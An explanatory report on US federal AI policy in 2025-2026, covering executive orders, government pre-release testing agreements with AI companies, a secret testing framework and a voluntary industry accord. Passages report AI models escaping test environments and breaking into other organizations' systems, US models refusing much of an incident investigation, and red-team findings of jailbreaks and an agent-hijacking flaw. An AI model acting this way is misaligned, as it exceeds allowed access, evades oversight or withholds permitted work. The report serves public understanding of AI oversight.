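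Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. He told White House advisers and agency heads to review everything officials had done under Biden's revoked order, and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with his policy of American dominance in AI. He also gave the White House budget office 60 days to rewrite two memoranda on how federal agencies use and buy AI. The office issued replacements in April 2025.

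Some of Biden's work took longer to undo. At his request, his science office published a framework in 2024 to encourage companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers' orders for dangerous sequences. Trump did not order a replacement until May 2025.

Biden's order also told the Defense Department to contract with the National Academies, which advise the government on science, for a study of how AI affects the risk from biological weapons. The academies published the study in March 2025, two months after Trump revoked the order, because the contract was still in force.

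Other arrangements had never depended on Biden's order for their legal force. The company pledges predated it, and the testing center and its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI continued under the Commerce Department's own powers. Biden had also built on an order about foreign hackers' use of American cloud computing, which Trump had signed on January 19, 2021, the last full day of his first term. Trump did not revoke that earlier order in 2025.

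### How long executive orders last

Biden's order did not last long, which is not unusual for an order that the next president opposes. *To Revoke or Not Revoke?* (2017), by the political scientist Sharece Thrower, examines how long executive orders lasted, using those that presidents issued between 1937 and 2013. It uses survival analysis, which estimates the risk that an order that has lasted so far will end in the next period. The method can include orders that were still in force when the data ended.

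Thrower found that how long an order lasts depends on the political circumstances when a president signs it and on those that follow. An order is less likely to last when the president in office is ideologically distant from the one who signed it.

By that standard, Executive Order 14110 was at high risk of revocation from the day Trump won. The Republican platform of July 2024 had promised to repeal it, so the timing was also unsurprising. The study tracks formal revocation, so it is less useful for orders that a new president leaves in place but ignores. Its data also end before Biden and Trump each began a term by revoking many of a predecessor's orders.

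### Why Trump's officials changed course

In December 2025, the administration issued an order against state AI laws. Only months later, in the spring of 2026, it turned toward testing, mainly because models had become much better at hacking.

In April, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because it considered the model too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for general release. Axios' *Trump AI executive order seeks early government access to advanced models* (2026) credited Mythos with softening the administration's "full-speed-ahead approach to AI". The research group Epoch AI later reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding them was unclear. Officials were reacting to a real change, even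 if some of the alarm was overdone.

By early May the White House's cyber office was drafting a plan for the Pentagon to test models before federal, state and local governments used them, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). People at the leading AI companies told Axios they were cooperating. They saw a partnership with the government as a way to avoid harsher measures.

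Officials then drafted an executive order with sections on cybersecurity and frontier models. The draft reportedly gave the government up to 90 days with a model before release. Trump was due to sign it on May 21 but postponed the signing, telling reporters, "I didn't like certain aspects of it." SiliconANGLE's *Trump delays AI executive order after tech industry pushback* (2026) cites a Politico report that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, a former White House adviser, had opposed the draft, while OpenAI had supported it.

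Trump signed the final version 12 days later, which cut the 90 days to 30. For companies that release a new model every few months, a 90-day wait could use up much of the time a model is among the leading products. The cut suggests that the objections had some effect, although Trump did not say which aspects he had disliked.

### How the June 2026 order works

Executive Order 14409 begins by praising the administration for removing the constraints that its predecessor had placed on AI developers. It then sets out a way for the government to examine their models before release. The procedure, in the text of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), runs as follows:

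1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack.
2. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on meets that standard.
4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
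5. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners, though press accounts often count them back from its public release. Because partners get the model first, the government may see it considerably more than 30 days before the public can buy access.

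Officials had 60 days, until August 1, to build the tests and design a voluntary framework for the remaining steps. The Commerce Department, which houses the testing center, has only a consulting role.

| Subject | Biden's reporting duty (2023) | Trump's testing procedure (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Force | Mandatory, under the Defense Production Act | Voluntary |
| What the government gets | Reports on training, security and test results | Access to the model itself |
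| Which models | Those above a published amount of computing power | Those above a classified level of hacking ability |
| Main risks | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control | Cyberattacks |
| Official in charge | Secretary of commerce | Director of the NSA sets the threshold |

The government seeks more from developers under the voluntary order than it did under Biden's mandatory one. Officials who receive a model can run their own tests, whereas under Biden's order they would have had to rely on the tests the company chose to run. Measuring hacking ability directly is also more accurate than counting operations, since a model's size doesn't reliably indicate how dangerous it is. However, developers cannot determine on their own whether their models are covered, which they could do under Biden's order. The voluntary order also would not cover a model that could help make a biological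 weapon but is poor at hacking.

The order keeps the procedure voluntary, so a company that declines to take part breaks no rule. One clause states that nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Another clause, standard in executive orders, prevents anyone from suing the government on the basis of the order, so a developer could not use it to enforce the promised confidentiality.

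### Ninety minutes in June

The order's clause against licensing applies only to the section that contains it. Trump left officials' existing legal powers intact, and officials used one of those powers ten days later.

On June 12 the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees in the United States, from using the models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit suing for information about the order, says in its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026) that the department's Bureau of Industry and Security gave the company 90 minutes to comply. The bureau relied on its power over exports, which Protect Democracy argues it had never used this way.

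Anthropic could not check its users' nationality on the spot, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to a letter from five Democratic senators (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026), the department had cited an undisclosed security concern, which officials later described as a narrow "jailbreak", a way to get past a model's safeguards. The senators wrote that after private negotiations, the department let a group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted all restrictions on June 30. They added that OpenAI limited access to its new GPT-5.6 model, also on June 26, after discussions with the administration.

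The government imposed a binding restriction in an afternoon and removed it 18 days later, using a statute that predates the models and without revoking or amending the June order. A company deciding whether to volunteer for testing now knows that officials have other options if it refuses. That makes the testing less voluntary in practice than on paper, although no one has shown that officials threatened to use those options over the framework itself.

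The senators worried about the effect on American companies. They noted that a Chinese AI lab's share price roughly doubled after the suspension, though one price rise is weak evidence that customers were switching.

In July, during an internal OpenAI test, the company's models escaped the test environment and broke into the network of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. No one had instructed them to do so. According to the senators, Hugging Face had to use a Chinese model to investigate the break-in because American models refused to do much of the work.

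The July break-in cannot explain the change of policy, because Trump had signed his order in June. It added to the pressure on the officials designing the framework, but the final version shows little sign of this. Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reported that the framework has no process for companies to tell the public about such incidents.

### The unpublished framework

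The White House announced on August 3 that it had met the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, officials presented the final version to a group of companies and said the administration would not publish it. The companies could not scan or photograph the document, so they have had to rely on memory. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that those present agreed to this.

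Most of what is publicly known about the framework's contents comes from people briefed on the meetings, who spoke to Axios for *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). They said the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose a risk to national security, but clearly defines neither "state-of-the-art" nor the risk. One source later described the definition to Axios as the government telling companies "you know what I mean".

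During the 30-day review, the company would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log everyone who used it. Officials from several parts of the administration would carry out the review. They encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. Testing at that stage makes the results more relevant to what the public will use, but it leaves little time to fix a serious problem.

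The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download, and states that nothing in it restricts them after release. Trump's order contains no such exemption. The exemption is odd from a security point of view, since testing before release matters most for models that nobody can recall. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials told companies at the August 4 meeting that they were considering adding open models.

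### Arguments over secrecy

The order classifies the hacking tests and the threshold. If the threshold were published, attackers would learn what the government considers dangerous, and developers could tune their models to stay just below it. But the order does not classify the framework itself, and the White House has not claimed it is classified. An official told Axios that just because something is unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast" it to everyone.

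Twenty-eight organizations wrote to Trump on September 9 asking him to release the framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). They ranged from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right. They accepted that the government might have good reasons to withhold some parts, but argued that it should still disclose the standards, the structure and how the process works. They wrote that a framework known only to the largest companies could entrench those companies' models and put smaller developers at a disadvantage. They also wanted Congress to see the framework while considering a law on the same subject.

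The secrecy may also keep companies out. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported that some in the industry feared firms that missed the briefing would decline to volunteer because they knew too little about the terms. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market research group, told Semafor that officials were creating a "de facto licensing regime" more arbitrary than anything under Biden. The order rules out licensing in law, but outsiders cannot tell whether officials are respecting that limit without seeing the terms they offer companies.

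Secrecy also makes it hard to tell whether the arrangement survives. When Trump revoked Biden's order, anyone could read both documents and see what had been revoked. But Trump's administration or the next one could rewrite the unpublished framework, or stop using it, without outsiders noticing. The public therefore cannot apply the first of the four tests of survival (whether the text still stands) or the fourth (whether its content is the same).

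On August 7, Protect Democracy sent four agencies Freedom of Information Act requests for the text of the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal basis. No agency had produced a document by September 1, when the group sued and asked a judge to order the release of the records by the end of the month.

The Democrats' criticism is mostly about process. The five senators who wrote in August supported "serious, technically informed action" against misuse of frontier models and asked for clear public standards set in law. Thrower found that ideological distance makes an order more likely to be revoked, and on this issue that distance may be smaller than it was in 2025. A Democratic president might well replace Trump's order with a more open one and keep the testing.

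### Whether companies have used it

The framework was still unpublished on October 6, when *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that two Democratic senators were asking how much the industry had influenced it.

It is less clear whether the government has reviewed any models under the framework. Protect Democracy told the court on September 1 that new models were "moving through the secret pre-release review now", but it was seeking an urgent ruling, which gave it a reason to present the process as already under way. Eight days later, a White House official told Axios only that the administration was still working with companies on "implementation". Sources also told Axios that companies still did not know how to approach the government or who would review their models.

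Both accounts could be true if officials were examining models case by case while they settled the procedure. They had already done something similar in June, when OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request before the framework existed. By early September, OpenAI had released Astra, its first model to reach the company's highest threshold for cybersecurity risk and so a very likely candidate for review. Without a public list of reviewed models, outsiders cannot tell whether Astra went through the new procedure, an older testing agreement or neither.

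## Testing agreements between AI companies and the US government

The Commerce Department had access to unreleased models well before the secret framework of August 2026, through agreements it signed with one company at a time. Anthropic and OpenAI signed in August 2024, under Biden, and kept sharing models after Trump took office. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. But since January 2025, Trump's officials have twice renamed the center that tests the models, three of its directors have left, and it has stopped publishing its findings.

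### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

The two memoranda of August 2024 provided for the center's access to new models and for joint research. In return, according to NIST, the center planned to work closely with its British counterpart to send each company suggestions for making its models safer.

Press accounts give less attention to testers' access to models after release, but it affects the quality of the tests. Testers have little time before a release, and hardly anyone has used the model yet, so continued access lets them test for longer and learn from what users have discovered.

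The memoranda were not legally binding, so the center's suggestions were only advice. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave a political reason for signing when he wrote that it was important for such testing to happen "at the national level", in a post quoted in SC Media's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST's AI Safety Institute*. OpenAI was opposing a California bill on frontier models at the time, and a federal tester would have strengthened its argument that states should not regulate them.

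NIST announced the agreements without releasing their text, and neither appears to have become public since. A memorandum on AI testing that the Commerce Department signed with the Department of Energy (2024) that summer gives some idea of how Commerce writes such documents. The two departments "intend to collaborate" through visits, exchanges of information and planning for joint research "as the Parties may deem appropriate", which obliges neither to do anything in particular. An agreement with a company would probably contain more about trade secrets, but if its main promises are worded similarly, it would be very hard to breach.

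### How the center tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet

The agreements led to a published evaluation within three months. Anthropic released an upgraded version of its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model on October 22, 2024, after the center and its British counterpart each tested it. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* summarized the results on November 19. A long technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024), as the two institutes were then known, explained the methods.

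The testers examined the model's skill at biology, hacking, and software and AI development, and how well its safeguards resisted attack. They first ran trial versions of their tasks and checked the results by hand for faults in their setup that might make the model seem weaker than it was. After fixing these, they ran the full set.

In many of the tests, the model worked as an agent, taking a series of actions with software tools instead of just answering a question. At each step, the testers' program sent the model a description of the task, a list of tools and a record of the previous steps. The model reasoned in writing and proposed a command. The program ran the command on an isolated virtual computer, added the output to the record and started the next step. This continued until the model finished the task or ran out of steps.

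The American center found that:

- on multiple-choice questions about practical biology research, the model did significantly worse than human experts in every category but one, reading tables of data;
- when it could use biology software, it beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences;
- it solved 13 of 40 public hacking challenges, while the best of the older models used for comparison solved 14;
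- on tasks that involved improving other AI models, it achieved on average 57 percent of the best improvement by humans, against 48 percent for the best comparison model;
- publicly known jailbreaks got past its built-in safeguards in most cases.

Some of these differences are too small to mean much. The testers calculated the uncertainty of each score by dividing the standard deviation of the results by the square root of the number of tasks. If a solved hacking challenge counts as 1 and an unsolved one as 0, the calculation for 13 out of 40 is:

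√(0.325 × 0.675) ÷ √40 ≈ 0.074

The score was 32.5 percent, with a standard error of about 7 percentage points. The two models differed by one challenge, or 2.5 points.

The testers spent far less than it would cost to pay a person to do the same tasks, so a user willing to spend more might have got better results from the model. They also cautioned that their findings did not indicate whether the model was "safe or appropriate for release".

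Anthropic had the initial findings before the release and went ahead. This may not have been reckless, since NIST noted that other models had the same weakness to jailbreaks and that companies have further ways to prevent misuse. But the case shows how little the memorandum allowed the center to do. The center could find a weakness and tell Anthropic, but Anthropic decided whether to release the model.

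The next published test, of OpenAI's o1 model, used expertise that few outside testers could have matched. Specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped with the hacking tests, and others from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with the biology tests. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* reported that o1 solved 18 of the same 40 hacking challenges, including three in cryptography that none of the comparison models had solved. The version OpenAI supplied had trouble using tools, and NIST warned that a better-adjusted one might score higher. Early testing often has this drawback because the company is still working on the model.

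The institutes described their time with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as "a limited period". *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, gives figures for later models, taken from system cards, the reports that companies publish alongside new models. The American center had one week with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, including at least two or three days of red-teaming, and one week with Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. Trump's June 2026 order allows up to 30 days, about four times as long.

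### New names and new tasks

In the first weeks of Trump's second term, it was unclear whether the center would survive. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". No one from the center attended, and its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, announced that month that she would step down, according to NBC News' *Trump administration cuts 'Safety' from AI Safety Institute*.

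The following week, Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025) reported that the administration was targeting the center in its mass firings of probationary employees. These are mostly recent hires, whom agencies can dismiss more easily than other staff. Because the center was new, most of its staff were on probation. Fortune (2025) observed that gutting the center would not fit well with the views of the new commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, who had praised NIST's work on AI at his confirmation hearing.

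Lutnick kept the center, and officials began changing its purpose. They started with its research consortium, which began in 2023 with more than 280 organizations and helps develop ways to measure AI. Members take part under a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), and NIST issued a new version in March 2025. According to *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove 'Ideological Bias'*, a Wired report reprinted by EMEA Tribune, the new version removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills NIST expected of members and asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". It also removed work on labeling AI-generated content and tracing where content comes from. B&T's *Trump wants America first AI* reports that the earlier terms had encouraged researchers to find and correct model biases related to gender, race, age or wealth.

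The new terms applied to the consortium's members and did not amend the memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI, but they showed which parts of the earlier agenda officials wanted to drop, including the work on labeling, which the companies had promised the White House in 2023. Whitford (2025) reported in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* that the directive on ideological bias had begun to reach government scientists by April. NIST later also removed "safety" from the consortium's name, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*.

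The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* announced the center's new name in June 2025 in combative terms. Lutnick complained that officials had long used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that these standards would no longer limit innovators.

The tasks listed below that quotation were much closer to the center's existing work. The center was to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests of capabilities that might threaten national security. The tests would focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The center would remain part of NIST and work with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies.

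The center's new tasks were to examine foreign AI systems for hidden flaws such as backdoors, assess how the United States was doing in international AI competition, and represent American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. The last task is odd for a testing laboratory, because the center would be advocating abroad for the same companies whose models it examined, which could make its judgments of those models look less neutral.

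The following month the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) confirmed that testing would continue. It called for the government to be at the forefront of evaluating national security risks in frontier models, and assigned the center to do this with the models' developers. It also recommended that NIST and other agencies recruit more AI experts, and that the center help organizations prepare for security incidents involving AI, as Cybersecurity Dive reported.

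The plan also gave the center a more political task. It was to study Chinese frontier models for censorship and agreement with Chinese Communist Party talking points, and publish the results "as appropriate", according to the law firm Steptoe's *National Security and the AI Action Plan*. Steptoe added that the center cannot issue regulations, although its findings might eventually prompt other agencies to do so.

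In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Bullock (2025) welcomed the plan's section on testing, in which the administration acknowledged that the most powerful systems might soon pose new national security risks. Five months after Vance's speech, the administration still disliked the word "safety" but had accepted much of the case for testing. Bullock added that the plan's value would depend on how agencies carried it out.

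### Testing continued under Trump

The companies kept sharing models during these changes. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* says that the center and its British counterpart tested several versions of Constitutional Classifiers, the company's system for detecting and blocking jailbreaks, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before their release. Anthropic released both models after Trump took office.

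The center also tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate websites and software for its user. The center found two previously unknown flaws that, in certain conditions, could let an attacker take remote control of a session and impersonate the user. Its researchers made the attack work about half the time by combining ordinary software flaws with a technique for hijacking the AI agent. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day, according to the law firm Burges Salmon.

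This turned out better than the test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's safeguards, probably partly because of the type of flaw. OpenAI could quickly fix a specific flaw in its software, whereas nobody knew how to make a model resist jailbreaks in general. OpenAI also had a commercial interest in fixing it. The episode is good evidence that the center can be useful to companies, but weaker evidence that they would take its advice if it meant delaying a release.

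In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) presented this work as part of Trump's AI Action Plan, but also said that the center had been helping American developers for the past year. It mentioned no new agreements. As far as the public record shows, the access that Biden's officials arranged continued for at least eight months under Trump before anyone announced a change in the terms.

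### The renegotiation and three more companies

When NIST announced the three new agreements on May 5, 2026, it did not say when it had renegotiated the earlier two. The renegotiated versions reflect the AI Action Plan of July 2025, so the parties must have completed them between then and May 2026.

The table compares the purposes in NIST's two announcements.

| Subject | August 2024 | May 2026 |
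|---|---|---|
| Policy behind the agreements | Biden's executive order and the White House pledges | Lutnick's directives and Trump's AI Action Plan |
| Access | Major new models, before and after release | Models before and after release |
| Focus of testing | Capabilities and safety risks across a range of areas | Capabilities and risks that matter for national security |
| Research | How to evaluate risks and reduce them | Frontier capabilities and AI security |
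| Benefit to companies | Feedback on possible safety improvements | Shared information that helps them improve products voluntarily, and a main contact in government |
| International aim | Collaboration with Britain's institute on feedback | Understanding the state of AI competition |
| Classified testing | Not mentioned | Supported |

These descriptions come from press releases, and each administration had reason to describe the work in its own terms. The Tom's Hardware article *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* concluded that the center's core function had stayed largely the same. That seems right for hacking and biology, where the center was already testing models in 2024.

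Continuity is less certain for other subjects. In 2024 the center also measured how well models could improve other AI systems, an ability that could speed up AI development beyond what people can supervise. Lutnick's list of demonstrable risks does not include this ability, although its wording would allow it. Bias and the labeling of AI-generated content are clearly no longer part of the research program. The purpose of the agreements has therefore survived in part, but officials narrowed the range of harms they wanted to study and added competition with China as a concern.

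NIST's count of more than 40 completed evaluations is hard to interpret. If the center began testing when the first two companies signed, it has averaged about two evaluations a month, which is a lot for a small organization. But NIST did not say what it counted as an evaluation. One could be anything from a few days' work on one feature to months of testing, and the total includes tests of models already on the market. NIST also did not say how many were completed under each administration.

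Companies take some risk when they hand over models with reduced or removed safeguards, so this practice is better evidence that they are cooperating seriously. NIST wrote that they do so "frequently", but the agreements may not require it.

In March 2026, two months before the announcement, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in a dispute over military uses of its models, but the Commerce Department kept its testing agreement with the company. Government access has thus survived both a change of president and a serious dispute between the new administration and a signatory. It now extends to all five companies that Tom's Hardware counted as leading American developers.

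### What the unpublished texts leave open

The May 2026 announcement came without the text of any of the five agreements. Several practical questions therefore have no public answer:

- Which models must a company offer, and who decides whether a new one is important enough?
- How long before release does the center get the model, and may the company shorten that time?
- Does the company have to supply a version without safeguards?
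- Who may publish the results, and can the company block publication?
- When do the agreements expire, and how much notice must a party give before leaving?

Even the legal form of the three newer deals is uncertain. A Commerce Department spokesperson told Axios that the deals with Anthropic and OpenAI were updated memorandums of understanding, but NIST called the newer ones simply "agreements".

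Without the texts, outsiders cannot tell how much the renegotiation changed. Officials might only have replaced a reference to Biden's order with one to Trump's plan. They might equally have given up the joint research on reducing risks, or obtained earlier access. NIST said the new agreements were drafted with "the flexibility required to rapidly respond" to advances in AI. Flexible terms would let the center request new kinds of tests without another negotiation, but they could also let a company provide less, or an administration ask for less, without a formal change that anyone could notice.

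There may be good reasons to keep parts of the agreements confidential, especially details of classified testing or of how companies protect their models, but the case for withholding everything is weaker. The British government has published its memoranda with Google DeepMind and OpenAI, so at least two of the five companies have accepted publication of a comparable document.

### Ten million dollars and no permanent director

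The center can make little use of its access if it lacks the people and computers to test what it receives. It gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press report of November 8, 2026, carried by ABC News. The comparison is unflattering because most of the companies whose models both institutes test are American. OpenAI, whose products the center examines, has urged policymakers to give the center more money and support.

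Other agencies give the center access to some specialists it could not afford to employ. In November 2024 the center set up a task force called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), with experts from the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. The task force kept expanding after the center was renamed in 2025, according to an updated version of NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. However, these experts answer to their own agencies, which can call them back to other work.

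Three directors have left since the center began. Kelly left in 2025. In April 2026, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, who left after four days. Tom's Hardware, citing the Washington Post, reported that White House officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic because of the company's dispute with the administration. Burns had moved across the country and given up his Anthropic shares to take the job.

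The department gave a milder account. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that an official thanked Burns for being willing to serve and said the department had decided to go in a different direction. Mitchell's sources said Burns was still in the process of joining when the department chose someone else.

A director who recently worked for a company whose models he would be testing raises a reasonable concern. Giving up the shares addressed the financial conflict, but a former employee may still favor old colleagues. But nearly everyone who has experience building frontier models has worked for one of a handful of companies. The reported objection was also specific to Anthropic, which the administration was fighting at the time. If the report is accurate, officials rejected Burns at least partly over a political dispute unrelated to his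 ability to run tests.

His replacement, Chris Fall, had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Fall led the center when it announced the three new agreements, and resigned on July 20, less than three months after his appointment. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) noted that the department was still working out how to develop AI standards at the time. A spokesperson told Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, that Arvind Raman had become acting head of the center while continuing to direct NIST, its parent agency. By early November the center still had no permanent director.

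Fall, who had just signed or overseen the companies' agreements, left 12 days before the August 1 deadline for the framework under Trump's June order. The agreements were with the center, so they did not lapse, and there is no sign that any company withdrew. But a voluntary arrangement depends largely on people who know whom to call and what the other side will tolerate, and a new director has to rebuild those relationships.

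In the autumn of 2026, the center took its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, so the new name does not mean the center now tests only systems more intelligent than people. Officials also applied the term more widely at the same time. NIST's overview of its AI work, first published in 2017, is now titled *Super intelligence* and was last changed on September 30, 2026.

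No law has established the center or set its budget, because bills to do so have not passed. Lutnick was therefore able to rename it and change its tasks by announcement, and a successor could do the same.

### Closer to the White House

On October 12, 2026, the news website The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the center to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which summarized the story, Lutnick had about six months earlier invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the center. That would have been in April, around the time Fall replaced Burns.

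A White House official told The Information that there had been problems coordinating with the Commerce Department, and that the center's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House made decisions on AI. This is plausible, because Trump's June order divided responsibility for frontier models among the Treasury, the National Security Agency and others, and companies complained in September that they did not know which officials would review their models. Someone in the White House could settle such disputes faster than the acting head of a small office inside NIST.

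The Associated Press report that ABC News carried in November described a looser arrangement. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office. The former officials spoke anonymously to protect people still working at the center. It is unclear whether the three officials had formally moved by then or whether the informal reporting had replaced that plan.

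Critics fear that political appointees could change or tone down findings to please the industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy nonprofit, told the Associated Press that she hoped for nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in such institutions. Supporters of the change argue that a center closer to the president would have more influence and perhaps more money. Both could be right, because a center with more influence over policy would also be a more attractive target for pressure.

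The center has always belonged to a department whose secretary the president appoints and can dismiss, so it was never legally independent. Its practical independence came from being inside NIST, which has a long reputation for staying out of politics, and from having several layers of management between its scientists and the White House. Officials who report directly to presidential advisers lose most of that distance. There is no known case of an altered finding, but the center is less independent than it was in 2024, even if the reorganization also makes it more effective.

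The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the center. In a statement, it pointed to Trump's new Super Intelligence Force and to a report on AI risks that he had commissioned from his science advisers, and promised continued American leadership.

### An end to published results

In 2024 the center published its results quickly, reporting on Claude 3.5 Sonnet four weeks after the model's release and on o1 within two weeks of its release. Both reports included scores, comparisons with other models and enough detail about the methods for outside researchers to criticize them.

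By September 2025 the center was disclosing less about its work with American companies. NIST's announcement that month contained no test results and referred readers to blog posts by OpenAI and Anthropic. The center did publish an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. This was consistent with the AI Action Plan, which called for published evaluations of Chinese models and was less specific about American ones.

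In June 2026, reports appeared that the White House had told the center to stop publishing altogether. *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (The Standing, 2026), a brief secondhand summary, attributes the instruction to Cairncross and other officials, who wanted to pause publication while they implemented Trump's June order. The summary is unreliable on at least one point. It describes all of the more than 40 evaluations as published, but NIST had called them only "completed", and some covered models that were still unreleased.

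There is better evidence for the halt itself. On June 26, Senator Ted Budd sent a letter with questions about the reports to the two White House officials, Cairncross and Kratsios, and not to Lutnick (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Budd is a North Carolina Republican, so the concern was not confined to Trump's opponents. The Associated Press confirmed in November that publication had stopped. It dated the first questions from Congress to August, but Budd's letter is earlier.

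If the account of the White House's reasoning is correct, the halt began with an understandable concern. The June order created classified tests of hacking ability, and a public report on a model's performance in similar tests could reveal what the classified ones measure. Detailed findings can also help attackers. Even in 2024, Britain's institute withheld its biology results. Companies might also be more willing to hand over models without safeguards if they know the results will stay private.

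None of this explains a complete halt very well. The center could publish its methods, a list of the models it had tested, or a summary with the sensitive parts removed, as it did for two models in 2024. A general halt would also stop the reports on Chinese models that the administration had requested. A temporary pause while officials wrote new rules would be easier to justify, but they finished the framework in August and the center was still not publishing three months later.

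A critical report might worry customers, investors and legislators, which made publication one of the few ways the center could influence a company that did not want its advice. The center had no power to delay a release or impose a fine. Publication also let other scientists check the center's work, and would have made it harder for an official to change a conclusion unnoticed. The practice of publishing has survived least well of everything the 2024 agreements led to. Most of what the public can now learn about the government's tests of American models comes from the developers' system cards.

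## The White House accord of September 2026

On September 29, 2026, six AI companies made new voluntary promises at the White House. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, they agreed to check their own models, hire outsiders to review those checks, and have their boards supervise the process. The accord appears to give government scientists no role, and there is no sign that it changed the Commerce Department's testing agreements or the secret August framework.

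President Trump signed the accord alongside Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX.

The companies had good reason to want to look careful. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in which their models reached beyond a test environment. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic alone had disclosed four cases of its models getting into other organizations' systems without permission. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the signing, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). On the morning of the signing, Trump promised that the government would not limit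 AI development.

### Four layers of control

The text fits on one page, and Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces or paraphrases most of it. Each company promises to:

1. run internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and make sure that the models do not hack into systems in unintended ways;
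2. give an internal team the job of confirming that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems;
3. bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls are operating as intended;
4. name an independent committee of its board to receive reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors, and to ensure that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards as models improve.

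American law has required a similar arrangement for listed companies' accounts since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed the Enron and WorldCom frauds. Managers keep financial controls, an outside auditor examines the accounts, and a committee of independent directors oversees the auditor. Congress also set up a board to write auditing standards and inspect the auditors, and made it a crime for executives to knowingly certify false reports. The accord has similar layers of oversight but no equivalent board or criminal penalty.

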